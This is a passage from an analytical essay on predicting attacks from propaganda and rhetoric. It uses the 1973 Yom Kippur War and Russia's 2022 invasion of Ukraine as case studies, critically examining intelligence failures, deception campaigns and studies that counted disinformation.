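Suppose a government stays quiet before half of its attacks, and in 80 per cent of the periods when it plans none. These invented figures are generous to the monitor, because they assume that half of all attacks follow a noticeable campaign. Silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, so an analyst who had put the risk at 2 per cent should lower it to about 1.3 per cent. If the government learns that it is being monitored and stays quiet before 80 per cent of its attacks, the ratio becomes 1 and the analyst should not lower the estimate.

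## The Yom Kippur War, 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel during Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Egypt wanted to regain the Sinai Peninsula and Syria the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in 1967. Israeli intelligence had seen most of the preparations but did not expect war. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had publicly threatened war for more than two years, then spoke more mildly in the last four months before the attack. Anyone who judged the risk of attack only by his hostility would have rated it higher before those four months than during them.

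Israel needed a warning more than most countries do because about three-quarters of its army were reservists, and calling them all up took roughly 24 hours. Its plans assumed that intelligence would give one or two days' notice. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones when the war began, according to the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a collection of translated documents and commentary.

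### Two years of threats

Sadat proclaimed 1971 the "year of decision" between war and peace, but the year ended and nothing had happened (Kipnis, 2023). *Strategic deception in the October War* (Mansour, 2023), an Egyptian account, attributes the threats of 1971 and 1972 mainly to domestic politics, because Egyptians were tired of the stalemate with Israel. Sadat continued to make threats. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, he called war inevitable and said he was ready to sacrifice a million soldiers.

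Sadat missed his own deadline by 21 months and stayed in power, which weakens the idea that empty threats are too damaging for leaders to make. The three-month rule that British analysts had used for Goebbels's promises would have wrongly predicted a war in 1971.

By late 1972, Israel had evidence of Egypt's intentions beyond speeches. Egypt had a new war minister and was moving advanced equipment to the Suez Canal, which separated the two armies. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered the army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes how ministers and generals discussed these reports. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, which produced Israel's official estimates, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal "close to zero". The prime minister, Golda Meir, was less sure: "It isn't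 logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Some weeks later, Israel learned that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment. Speeches, troop movements and secret reports had all suggested an attack, but Zeira, who discounted them, turned out to be right. The Mossad's report may also have been accurate, since Sadat could have given the order and then changed his mind.

### The Concept

Zeira's confidence rested on what Israelis later called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Tovy explains the reasoning in *From Maneuvers to War*. During the War of Attrition, which Egypt and Israel fought along the canal until 1970, Israeli aircraft had hit strategic targets in Egypt, and Egypt could not respond in kind. Military Intelligence assumed that Egypt would want to disable Israel's air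 bases before it risked another war, and did not expect it to have the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976.

This inference would have been sensible if Egypt had meant to reconquer all of Sinai, but in October 1972 Sadat settled on a smaller war. His army would seize a strip of land eight to twelve kilometres wide beyond the canal and stay there under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles, so it did not need to reach Israel's air bases. Israeli analysts were broadly right about the limits of Egypt's forces but wrong about Sadat's aims.

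In April 1973 Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt, which met the Concept's own condition for an Egyptian attack, according to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013). The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but when that time came, the army and its intelligence branch ignored the directive.

The most damaging part of the Concept was the assumption that Syria would fight only alongside Egypt. By 30 September the Syrian army could go to war without further preparation. Military Intelligence discounted this warning because it mistakenly believed that Egypt was only holding an exercise. It decided that the Syrians were taking defensive precautions or planning a raid. Either was plausible, because Israel had shot down twelve Syrian aircraft in an air battle on 13 September.

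Egypt made the exercise convincing. Its army had held large manoeuvres every spring and autumn since 1968, and Israel knew the scenario for the exercise due to start on 1 October. The orders set a goal of conquering all of Sinai in seven days, which was so far beyond the army's abilities that it suggested training. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October. Over several weeks, convoys had carried bridging equipment to the canal, hidden some of it there and driven away. Brigade and battalion commanders learned only on 5 October that they were going to war, so if Israel had listened to their conversations the day before, it would have heard officers who believed they were on an exercise.

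### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt and Syria would attack in May. Egypt was gathering troops, artillery and bridging equipment near the canal. *Fifty years on* (Okasha, 2023), another Egyptian account, recalls that Sadat told Newsweek he intended to launch a military operation soon. On 24 April Zeira told ministers that war in May was unlikely and that Egypt was trying to "inflate the threats of war", according to minutes quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*.

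The army went on alert all the same, under the code name Blue-White. It formed a new armoured division, moved supply depots closer to the front and revised its plans for fighting on two fronts. When no attack came, the army returned to normal and Zeira's standing within it rose.

Mobilisation is expensive for a country that relies on reservists, because every call-up takes people away from their jobs. It can also look like preparation for an attack, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, expected foreigners to accuse Israel of calling up its reserves to start a war. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, describes a fear in October that full mobilisation would cause escalation. Historians disagree about why Israel called up reserves in the spring. Tovy writes that the army began to mobilise them in response to the warnings, but *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, which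 draws on minutes from the time, connects the call-up with the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If the call-up was for the parade, the alert cost less than is usually thought. Some of the spending also brought lasting improvements, such as the new division.

It is not certain that the May alarm was false. Most Israelis believed that Egypt and Syria had been about to attack and that Israel's preparations deterred them. On that view, the alert succeeded, and anyone who remembered it as a false alarm learned the wrong lesson. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects this view, using Egyptian memoirs as well as the Israeli minutes. Okasha also holds that Sadat did not intend to attack in May, and adds that Egypt wanted to measure Israel's reactions and get it used to alerts. That may be true, but accounts written after a successful surprise tend to make everything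 look planned. Tovy leaves open what Egypt intended in May.

Any warning system has this difficulty, because a warning that prevents an attack looks the same afterwards as a false alarm. Israel came close to another such case just before the war. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, suggested that publishing Egypt's plan might avert the attack. If Israel had published it and Egypt had not attacked, sceptics could have counted Zamir's warning as one more mistake.

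### Sadat lowers his voice

From June 1973 Sadat's speeches became more moderate. In July he called for more diplomatic pressure through the United Nations, and in other speeches he said that Egypt should concentrate on its economy for the time being. According to Mansour, Egypt instructed its diplomats at the United Nations on 27 September to take a "peaceful" tone. These were official statements, and Israeli newspapers regularly reported Sadat's new moderation.

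State media was still hostile to Israel, but its language pointed to an economic campaign. Al-Ahram, the newspaper that served as the regime's official voice, ran editorials about defeating Israel with the "oil weapon", by which Arab producers would cut supplies until the United States put pressure on Israel. A monitor might have counted plenty of hostile articles in the last weeks before the war, but sorting them by meaning would have shown less and less about fighting.

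A third channel was leaks with a hidden purpose, Egypt's closest equivalent to covert accounts. Egyptian planners fed Arab and foreign journalists stories about poor maintenance, missing weapons and quarrels with Syria. In March, for example, the Israeli newspaper Maariv quoted the Washington Post's correspondent in Cairo, whose Egyptian sources had told him that the country's air defences were wide open and that many in the army thought a new war would be suicidal. Software might have counted the American and Israeli articles as two independent reports, although both relied on the same Egyptian sources. The stories were also convincing because the army had been in a bad state after Sadat sent home his Soviet advisers in July 1972, though it had since recovered.

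The planners knew which stories would work because they had studied interviews in which Israeli leaders explained why Egypt could not attack. They then read the Israeli press to see whether the deception was succeeding. Some of the peaceful talk was sincere, however. Sadat kept the plan secret from his foreign minister, so the minister could discuss a settlement with the Americans in good faith. Tovy thinks Sadat may have been keeping a diplomatic option open.

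The table estimates what a monitor would have reported if it had compared military threats by Egyptian leaders and state media with those of the previous few months. The estimates are based on descriptions of tone rather than counts of articles.

| Period | Egyptian rhetoric | Likely reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Sadat's "year of decision" | Surge | No war |
| Late 1972 | Bellicose speeches by Sadat and senior officials | Surge, smaller if the baseline was already high | No war |
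| April–May 1973 | Sadat's threat in Newsweek | Surge | No war |
| June–August 1973 | Talk of diplomacy, the economy and oil | Fall | No war yet |
| September–5 October 1973 | Mild tone continues | Normal | War on 6 October |

In this reconstruction, the monitor would have raised three alarms, none followed promptly by war, and then missed the attack. A rolling baseline would have made the miss worse by hiding the earlier fall in threats. Suppose that Egyptian leaders and newspapers made 20 threats a week in the spring, with a standard deviation of 5, and only 8 a week from June. The surge score in June would have been (8 − 20)/5, or −2.4, and an analyst might have noticed the drop. By late September, the baseline would have fallen to about 8 and the score would have returned to about zero.

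A fixed baseline would have kept the drop visible, but someone would still have had to decide what it meant. In December 1941 the warning sign was that Radio Tokyo stopped making peace appeals, whereas in 1973 Egypt sounded more peaceful when it was just as close to war. A contrast between mild speeches and massed troops would not be a reliable indicator either, because a government holding a routine exercise would produce it too.

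### The last ten days

In late September King Hussein of Jordan came to Israel in secret to warn Meir that war was coming. On 30 September Zeira told the general staff that Sadat's latest speech indicated war was not imminent, so the official estimate now included Sadat's milder rhetoric as evidence. Meir held another assessment on 3 October, at which, according to Ynet, Hussein's warning was set aside.

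American intelligence also failed to predict the war. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, briefed the CIA on 4 October but met with scepticism. That afternoon the American intelligence agencies reported that they did not expect war. An official inquiry, quoted in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, later called such conclusions "starkly" wrong. Israel had asked the Americans for guidance, and American analysts in turn relied on Israel's estimate, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

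By 5 October the families of Soviet advisers were leaving in a hurry. Zeira offered several explanations, including that Moscow feared an Israeli attack, and told the general staff that the likelihood of war was ["low and even lower than low"]. That day his own branch circulated a long list of warning signs. Five of its six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals did not know this because they received only a single official estimate. Elazar was worried enough to put the regular army on high alert (Even 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). At 4.45 that afternoon Military Intelligence received an urgent message linking the Soviet departures to a coming war (The Times of Israel, *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*).

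The decisive report came from Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who spied for the Mossad. Zamir met him in London, and at 3.50 a.m. on 6 October Meir's military secretary woke her to say that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* describes the estimate changing from "low probability" to near certainty. At 8.05 Zeira still told a meeting that he doubted Sadat would attack. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted to call up 50,000 to 60,000 reservists, but Meir sided with Elazar, who wanted 200,000. The attack began at 1.55 p.m., several hours before the time Marwan had given.

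This supports Dahl's argument that leaders act on specific intelligence, since one message with a date led them to act within hours after weeks of troop reports had failed to. In *Not by intelligence failure alone*, the retired Israeli general Hacohen (2020) disagrees with the idea that warning consists of one "golden" item. He thinks the wider perceptions of the people who receive it matter just as much. Zeira's doubts that morning are a good example.

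### How much did the earlier alarms matter?

Writers on warning often use 1973 to illustrate the cry-wolf effect. Israel had braced in December 1972 and in the spring of 1973 for attacks that did not come, so by October another report of bridging equipment was easier to dismiss.

It is reasonable to trust warnings somewhat less after a false alarm. Suppose an analyst knows of three past alarms, one of which came before a war, and so gives the next alarm a one-in-three chance of being right. If three more alarms pass without a war, the estimate falls to one in six. The lower estimate is informative unless the enemy staged the alarms to produce it. Whether a one-in-six chance justifies mobilising depends on how the harm of being caught unprepared compares with the cost of a needless call-up. Israel lost 2,569 soldiers in the war, so even a fairly small chance justified an expensive response.

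There are good reasons to doubt that the cry-wolf effect explains much of what happened, though. Zeira had put the chance of a canal crossing close to zero in December 1972, before the spring alert, so that alert cannot have created his disbelief. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* argues that the government, the general staff and the intelligence services never regarded war as imminent that spring, in which case the alert was not much of a false alarm.

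The earlier scares probably had more effect on the people who listened to Zeira than on Zeira himself. He had twice correctly predicted that there would be no war, which made him look like an excellent forecaster. But wars are rare, so anyone who predicts "no war" every month will almost always be right, and his record did not show whether he could recognise a coming war.

### Betts, Bar-Joseph and the Agranat Commission

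After the war the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission found that Military Intelligence had ample warning but misread it because its officers held too rigidly to the Concept. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It found no fault with Dayan and praised Meir. Elazar protested that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different standards, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. He had a point, since he had asked for the larger mobilisation on the last morning and Dayan had resisted it.

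Shlaim argued in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) that hindsight helped the commission separate signals from noise more clearly than anyone could have beforehand. Wohlstetter had made a similar point about Pearl Harbor.

The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable, however a government reforms its agencies. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, so an honest analyst can seldom be certain, and leaders fill the gap with what they already believe. They often dismiss correct estimates. Betts therefore blamed failed attack warnings mainly on the psychology of leaders, and less on analysts who missed relevant data.

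Betts also doubted the usual remedies. An agency that always plans for the worst case will raise alarms so often that people stop listening. An official devil's advocate, whose job is to challenge the prevailing view, may become a routine that everyone ignores. Israel set up a unit of this kind after the commission's report, and Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023.

The Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph puts far more weight on what particular officers did. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), he examines a secret set of listening devices that Israeli leaders regarded as insurance against surprise. Only Zeira could order their use. From June 1973 his branch ran them only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they worked, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Elazar and Dayan thought the devices were operating, so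 they were reassured when they heard nothing alarming from them. Bar-Joseph regards this misunderstanding as the missing explanation for why Israel failed to mobilise in time despite its wealth of information.

Nobody has fully explained Zeira's conduct. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarises a psychological study that found he had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, asks whether he deliberately misled his superiors and how likely the devices were to have given a warning that could have prevented the surprise. The second question is hard to answer because Egypt kept the attack secret from most of its own officers until the last day or two, so they could not have revealed it earlier.

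Betts's claim that intelligence failures will keep happening is compatible with Bar-Joseph's view that a different intelligence chief could have avoided this one. But Bar-Joseph has the stronger case on the events themselves. Betts describes leaders who reject correct estimates, which does not fit 1973 very well, because the estimate that reached Meir was wrong. Most of the analysts who had it right worked under the man who overruled them.

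### Adding a machine

If Betts is right, more data would have changed little. Suppose a monitor had issued a report that was ten times more likely to appear before a war than at other times. Someone who had put the chance of war at 10 per cent should then have raised it to about 53 per cent, while someone who had put it at 0.1 per cent should have raised it only to about 1 per cent. They could agree about the monitor's accuracy and still disagree about whether to mobilise. To change Zeira's mind, the monitor would have had to undermine the Concept itself, for instance by continually reminding everyone who relied on his estimate that Libyan and Iraqi aircraft had arrived.

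Bar-Joseph's account suggests that a more practical improvement is to send the evidence to several people, so that one officer cannot hold it back. Meir might have acted sooner if she had known that five of the six senior analysts expected war. But a narrative monitor would have been a poor choice for this purpose, because in the last weeks of September it would have shown her that Egyptian threats were at normal levels. That would have given Zeira apparently independent support for his view.

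The listening devices also show that users need to know when a system has stopped collecting. A monitor that has lost access to a platform can display the same flat line as when the enemy is quiet, and a minister who sees only that line cannot tell the two situations apart.

Even a minister who believed the alarm would have had limited choices. Meir and Dayan refused to strike first on 6 October because they feared losing American support, and Doran's *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* argues that Israel's leaders might have acted much the same under any circumstances. An earlier warning could still have helped them mobilise. Elazar said that reservists called up on the morning of 6 October would be ready around the middle of the next day, so calling them up a day earlier could have had them ready at about the time the attack began.

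## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after months of massing troops near the border, a buildup visible in commercial satellite images. Unlike Sadat in 1973, Vladimir Putin had grown more threatening as the attack approached. This case has better measurements than any earlier one because several groups of researchers were counting Russian messages at the time and others did so afterwards. Their findings range from an enormous surge to hardly any increase, mostly because they counted different channels over different periods.

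### What analysts learned from Crimea

The expectation that online campaigns come before Russian force dates from 2014. Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled on 22 February after months of protest, and by the 27th Russian troops without insignia had captured strategic sites in Crimea. Automated posts flooded social media in the first months of 2014 and made credible information hard to find, according to NATO StratCom COE's bulletin *Robotrolling* (2022). Russian television broadcast invented stories, including one that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a three-year-old boy (Institute for War and Peace Reporting, *Ukraine*).

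But that story aired in July, about four months after Russia annexed Crimea. A campaign that began when Yanukovych fled would have given at most five days' notice of the operation in Crimea. The NATO centre has no comparable counts from those weeks because it started monitoring in 2017. So there is better evidence that propaganda accompanied Russian force in 2014 than that it came first. Analysts came to expect both, and some later found the absence of a campaign reassuring.

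### A record rise and no invasion

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved about 100,000 troops towards Ukraine, officially for exercises. Russian officials accused Ukraine of preparing to attack the Donbas, the eastern region where Moscow had backed separatists since 2014, and of killing a child there with a drone. The Atlantic Council's *Narrative Warfare* (2023) notes that international monitors could not establish who was responsible for the child's death.

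Covert accounts became busier too. The second 2021 issue of NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* reported the largest rise in inauthentic Russian-language activity since the centre began counting. English-language activity did not rise, and the number of bots (automated accounts) was still far below the level of four years earlier. The rise also followed a quiet winter. That year's first issue had recorded a fall in bot posts from 3,700 to 2,600 on VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network similar to Facebook.

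At the end of April Russia's defence minister announced a partial withdrawal, and no invasion followed that year. Military exercises probably explain much of the bot activity. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, had already relayed the centre's finding that inauthentic accounts amplified the coverage in pro-Kremlin outlets whenever a military exercise took place. But an exercise can be a cover for an attack, so a monitor that ignored every rise in bot activity during exercises would miss some of the cases it was built to catch.

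The spring 2021 surge was a false alarm if an attack has to follow within three months, but a correct warning, with ten months' lead time, if the limit is a year. Some of the heavy equipment stayed near Ukraine after the troops left, which supports the second reading. Anyone calculating a monitor's precision needs to set the limit before looking at the results.

### The autumn of 2021

The earliest apparent signal of the final build-up came from Twitter. Mythos Labs, an organisation that tracks disinformation, found that suspicious pro-Russian accounts became much more active from mid-October 2021, two weeks before the first reports of a new build-up on Ukraine's borders. IWPR suggested before the invasion that such a spike might be a precursor to military escalation. If so, the spike gave more than four months' notice. But the Atlantic Council records that Russia had kept sending troops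 towards Ukraine after its September exercises ended, so the build-up may have begun before the spike.

Mythos Labs reported that tweets about Ukraine rose by 3,334 per cent, from 6 a day earlier in the year to 213 a day in November. The rise is less impressive than it sounds because the tweets came from 58 accounts, as Kalenský (2022) pointed out in *The Kremlin's messaging on Ukraine*. The average account went from one tweet every ten days to nearly four a day. If Mythos Labs chose these accounts because they were busy in November, they would almost inevitably look quiet before then.

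TRT World's *As tensions soar over Ukraine, who is responsible for disinformation?* reported that the 697 accounts in the next Mythos Labs count included those of John Pilger and Glenn Greenwald, well-known journalists who criticised Western policy under their own names. The IWPR article is not independent confirmation, because its writer, Olga Tokariuk, was also the lead author of a Mythos Labs report in March, according to eesti.ca. That report found a rise of over 1,000 per cent in the second half of February, which includes the first five days of the war.

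Kalenský reported in January 2022, before the invasion, that monitoring projects contradicted one another. In EUvsDisinfo, a European Union database of pro-Kremlin disinformation, mentions of Ukraine fell from 142 in June 2021 to 47 in November. Texty, a Ukrainian project that scans Russian websites, recorded sharp rises in the use of "crisis" and "invasion" in the last two months of the year, while "war", "provocation" and "Donbas" stayed level. An analyst could have reported a surge or denied one depending on which words they counted. Some of the uses of "invasion" probably came from Russian outlets mocking Western reports that one was coming.

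The official statements were easier to follow. In July Putin published an essay that called independent Ukraine an "anti-Russia project". In October Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, wrote that talking to Ukraine's leaders was pointless. In November Russia's foreign intelligence service compared Ukraine's situation to Georgia's just before Russia invaded in 2008. In December Putin said that events in the Donbas looked like genocide, a deputy foreign minister threatened a military response if NATO did not rule out expansion, and Moscow published demands that NATO was unlikely to accept. Kalenský read these statements together as an organised campaign that could justify future aggression as self-defence. The campaign could also have been meant to win concessions by frightening people, and he concluded that nobody could say with confidence whether Russia would invade.

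Semantic Visions, a Czech data company, analysed 55,000 items about Ukraine from Russian websites over the year to 5 January 2022, seven weeks before the invasion, and found that hostility had been falling since early December. Bloomberg's *Russia's State Media Is Curbing Its Hostile Coverage of Ukraine* called this a potential "positive glimmer". The pattern was almost identical to the previous spring, when hostility had peaked shortly before the troops began to withdraw, so the closest precedent in the data suggested de-escalation. Bloomberg warned that the decline was one indicator among many, and Russia's New Year holidays overlapped with the last days of the count.

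### Stories that Ukraine was about to attack

Two days before the invasion, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published *Russian outlets steadily increased claims that Ukraine will start a war* (2022), which looked for a likely pretext: the claim that Ukraine was about to attack. The lab searched ten state-owned and pro-Kremlin news sites from 1 November to 28 January. Keywords brought up 2,888 articles, and the researchers judged 317 relevant after reading them. A monitor that relied on the keywords alone would have counted about eight irrelevant articles for every relevant one.

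DFRLab reported that these stories rose by nearly 50 per cent in January compared with the two previous months, but its own counts show a larger rise. Of the 317 articles, 151 appeared in January and 166 in the two previous months, an average of 83 a month. January's count was therefore 82 per cent higher than that average, even though it stopped on the 28th. DFRLab's figure may have come from January's share of the total, which was 48 per cent.

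The daily pattern matters more for warning than either percentage. The lab lists 20 articles on 23 January, 18 on the 24th and 79 from the 26th to the 28th. That leaves 34 for the other 23 days, or about 1.5 a day, compared with 2.7 a day in November and December. Articles carrying the story were less frequent than in those two months until about a month before the invasion, when their number jumped.

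A month's notice is useful, but Russian outlets may partly have been responding to Western governments. The jump began as Britain accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly government in Kyiv, and it continued as the European Union and President Joe Biden threatened sanctions. A monitor cannot easily tell whether a government is preparing a pretext or responding to accusations, particularly when it is doing both.

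The Atlantic Council study, which the same lab carried out after the invasion, covers the seventy days before the attack. Four Russian speakers read all 10,783 articles that the lab collected from fourteen outlets. Articles alleging Ukrainian aggression peaked at 395 on 19 February and 418 on 21 February, five and three days before the attack. The peaks followed claims by separatist officials that Ukraine had shelled a kindergarten and sent saboteurs to blow up chlorine tanks. Those officials were the source for 1,250 of the 1,888 articles on this theme. The lab found no conclusive evidence that the outlets coordinated with one another.

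This is good evidence that Russia built a pretext in the final week. It is weaker evidence of a general surge, because the lab designed many of its searches around seven events, six of which fell in the last eight days. For example, the lab searched for the alleged saboteurs only from 18 February, so those searches could not have found anything earlier.

The most common theme over the seventy days was that Russia wanted peace. It appeared in 2,201 articles, most of them about Russia's demand for security guarantees. Russian outlets kept making peace appeals until the end of the period, whereas American analysts had noticed in December 1941 that Radio Tokyo made none. Stories about Nazis peaked on 1 January, after a nationalist rally in Kyiv, and did not increase before the attack, although Putin gave "denazification" as one of his war aims.

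### Enormous percentages

The largest study of the case covers military bloggers on Telegram. For *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (2024), Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues collected the full history of 989 accounts, with 5.3 million posts and 3.3 million images. They reported that posts rose by 8,925 per cent and images by 5,352 per cent in the two weeks before the invasion. But these figures compare 15 February with 24 February, the day the invasion began, so they include posts made in response to it.

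A change of trend on 4 February is a better candidate for a warning, because it came twenty days before the attack. The team found it with a statistical test for sudden changes, and reported that posts then grew by an average of 259 per cent a day until 22 February. This cannot be a compound rate, because the number of posts would then have multiplied about ten billion times in eighteen days. The size of the early rise is hard to judge without the daily counts.

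The team also analysed 144,048 images from 15 February to 15 March, but only nine of those 29 days came before the invasion. The total was about four times that of the same period in 2021, far less than the 54-fold rise in the headline. The accounts posted 117,714 images over the same dates in 2023, during the war, so a monitor still using the 2021 baseline would have issued constant warnings.

Software sorted the images into 1,988 groups by visual similarity. Two experts examined 362 groups and judged 33 to be politically important. The published examples include a Ukrainian stamp mocking a Russian warship and a meme about the "Ghost of Kyiv", a legendary fighter pilot. Both ridicule Russia and date from after the invasion, so they are poor examples of Russian preparation for war.

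Theisen and colleagues say that they did not assess coordination. In an interview published by the University of Notre Dame, Tim Weninger, one of the team, called the study "proof" that propaganda on social media predicts violence. He also acknowledged seeing no such build-up before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The bloggers are hard to classify as either official or covert channels, since many posted openly and held no official position. Experts chose the accounts after the war had begun, and may have favoured bloggers whom the war had made prominent.

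Soon after the invasion, Cyabra, an Israeli monitoring firm, reported that anti-Ukrainian posts by its sample of Twitter accounts had risen by 11,000 per cent on 14 February compared with a few days earlier. A rise from 2 posts to 222 would produce the same percentage, so the figure means little without the number of posts.

*Suspicious Twitter Activity around the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), drew on more than 60 million tweets posted since 1 February and found that the number of new accounts jumped on the day of the invasion. A follow-up by OSoMe (2022) counted about 320,000 new accounts in the 24 days before the attack but had no earlier period to compare this with. The researchers found no evidence that the new users were spreading Russian propaganda on a large scale.

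### Too few bots

The strongest evidence against a covert surge comes from NATO StratCom COE. After the invasion, it compared the period from 1 August 2021 to 20 February 2022 with the previous six months. It looked for automated accounts and coordinated anonymous human accounts among those posting about NATO's presence in Poland and the Baltic states. The last column of the table multiplies the centre's message counts by its bot shares, so those figures are approximate.

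| Messages | February–July 2021 | August 2021–20 February 2022 | Share from bots | Bot messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets | 11,300 | 45,000 | 13 per cent, then 12 | 8, then 26 |
| Russian tweets | 7,200 | 12,700 | 36 per cent, then 30 | 14, then 19 |
| VK posts | 58,000 | 86,000 | 15 per cent in the later period | 63 in the later period |

Bots posted more than before, but everyone else's activity grew faster. The centre judged that the volumes were too low to signal an imminent invasion, even in retrospect. A single news story can easily double a volume of a few dozen tweets a day, and many of the spikes followed news, such as statements by Western leaders that NATO would not fight in Ukraine. Eighty per cent of the most popular Russian-language tweets criticised the Kremlin, so a simple count of posts about NATO would have risen mainly because of Russia's opponents.

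The centre also examined claims of genocide in the Donbas, which other analysts said had surged unusually in the last ten days before the invasion. Putin used the word at a press conference with the German chancellor on 15 February. Almost all the tweets that mentioned both "Donbas" and "genocide" also mentioned Putin, so the covert accounts were repeating an official statement. The transcript of the press conference would have given the same warning sooner.

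This study also has weaknesses. The centre argued that any obvious signal would show up in talk about NATO, because the alliance is prominent in Russian propaganda, but a campaign about Ukraine need not mention Poland or Estonia. The study's baseline included the record rise of spring 2021, which made the later activity look smaller. Averages over nearly seven months can also hide a two-week burst. The conclusion is sound for the accounts the centre watched but more doubtful for Russian covert activity as a whole.

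Other researchers did find covert activity about Ukraine. Miburo's *Are Pro-Russian Bot Swarms Making A Comeback?* describes accounts that flooded Twitter on 26 January with identical replies about embassy evacuations. Stanford University's *Full-Spectrum Pro-Kremlin Online Propaganda about Ukraine* describes a fake persona that posted the same anti-Ukrainian story on several Russian-language blogs on 10 and 11 February. According to Stanford University's *Pro-Kremlin Twitter Network Takes Aim at Ukraine and COVID-19*, Twitter also removed a network that had promoted a pro-Russian news site before the invasion, but it did not share the data with outside researchers until 24 August 2022, six months after the invasion began.

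The main counts compare as follows.

| Study | Channel | Period and baseline | Result | Made before or after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Labs, reported by IWPR | Suspicious Twitter accounts | Late 2021, against earlier in the year | Up over 3,000 per cent, starting in mid-October | Before |
| Semantic Visions, reported by Bloomberg | Russian websites | Year to 5 January 2022, against earlier months | Hostility fell from early December | Before |
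| DFRLab | Ten state and pro-Kremlin sites | January 2022, against November and December | Sharp rise in late January | Before, by two days |
| Atlantic Council | Fourteen state and pro-Kremlin outlets | Last seventy days, with no earlier baseline | Peaks on 19 and 21 February | After |
| Theisen and colleagues | Military bloggers on Telegram | February 2022, against the earlier trend | Change on 4 February, huge rise by invasion day | After |
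| Cyabra | Sample of Twitter accounts | 14 February 2022, against a few days earlier | Up 11,000 per cent | After |
| OSoMe | New Twitter accounts | From 1 February 2022, with no earlier baseline | Jump on invasion day | After |
| NATO StratCom COE | Covert accounts on Twitter and VK | August to 20 February, against the previous six months | More bot posts, smaller share | After |

In early January 2022, a government that followed all the available counts would have seen a steep rise among a few dozen Twitter accounts and a month-long fall in hostile coverage. Most of the evidence for a surge in the last three weeks before the invasion comes from researchers who already knew the date of the attack.

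### Why the quiet was misleading

Military analysts generally thought war was probable because of the troops on the border. According to NATO StratCom COE, social scientists were more doubtful, partly because they saw little messaging to prepare Russians for war. Their reasoning was sensible, since a large war would bring casualties and sanctions, and the propaganda in 2014 had been obvious.

Russian leaders seem to have expected an easy victory, and a government that expects a short war has less need to prepare the public for hardship. Secrecy also limited what the propagandists could do, since people who do not know that a war is coming can neither prepare the public for it nor give it away. The centre found little sign that they had been involved in the invasion plan. "War on Fakes", a notorious pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, appeared only hours after the attack, and the authorities began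 an intermittent campaign to censor the Russian internet in the second week. The "Z" painted on Russian tanks became the main symbol of the war within two days, reportedly to the despair of propagandists who had to explain a letter with no earlier meaning. Egypt had likewise kept its 1973 war plan from its foreign minister.

The claim that domestic messaging was absent is also debatable. The television presenter Vladimir Solovyov asked in November why Russia should stop at Ukraine, and the head of StopFake told Kalenský that guests on Russian television were talking about invading the whole country. In December nearly 40 per cent of Russians told the independent pollster Levada that war with Ukraine was quite likely, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2022). There were no public figures for how much airtime the subject received. Researchers who counted tweets and articles may have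 missed television, the channel that mattered most to older Russians.

Some experts doubted that Russia would invade because they saw too little propaganda, while others doubted it because they saw too much. Larissa Doroshenko, a scholar of political communication, told TRT World that if Russia wanted to invade it would do so "quietly", and that the noise looked like a public relations campaign. Without figures on how Russia had behaved before earlier attacks and bluffs, neither argument could settle whether it would invade.

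Propaganda was a secondary consideration for most forecasters. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a later survey of expert forecasts, finds that they reasoned mainly from what an invasion would do to Russia. They expected it to bring long fighting, sanctions and isolation, and concluded that Putin would avoid it. They predicted these consequences correctly, but wrongly assumed that Putin saw them the same way or would be unwilling to take the risk. Timofeev (2022), who had himself doubted that Russia would invade, admitted in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* that many people had laughed off the warnings as anti-Russian propaganda.

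### What the American and British warning rested on

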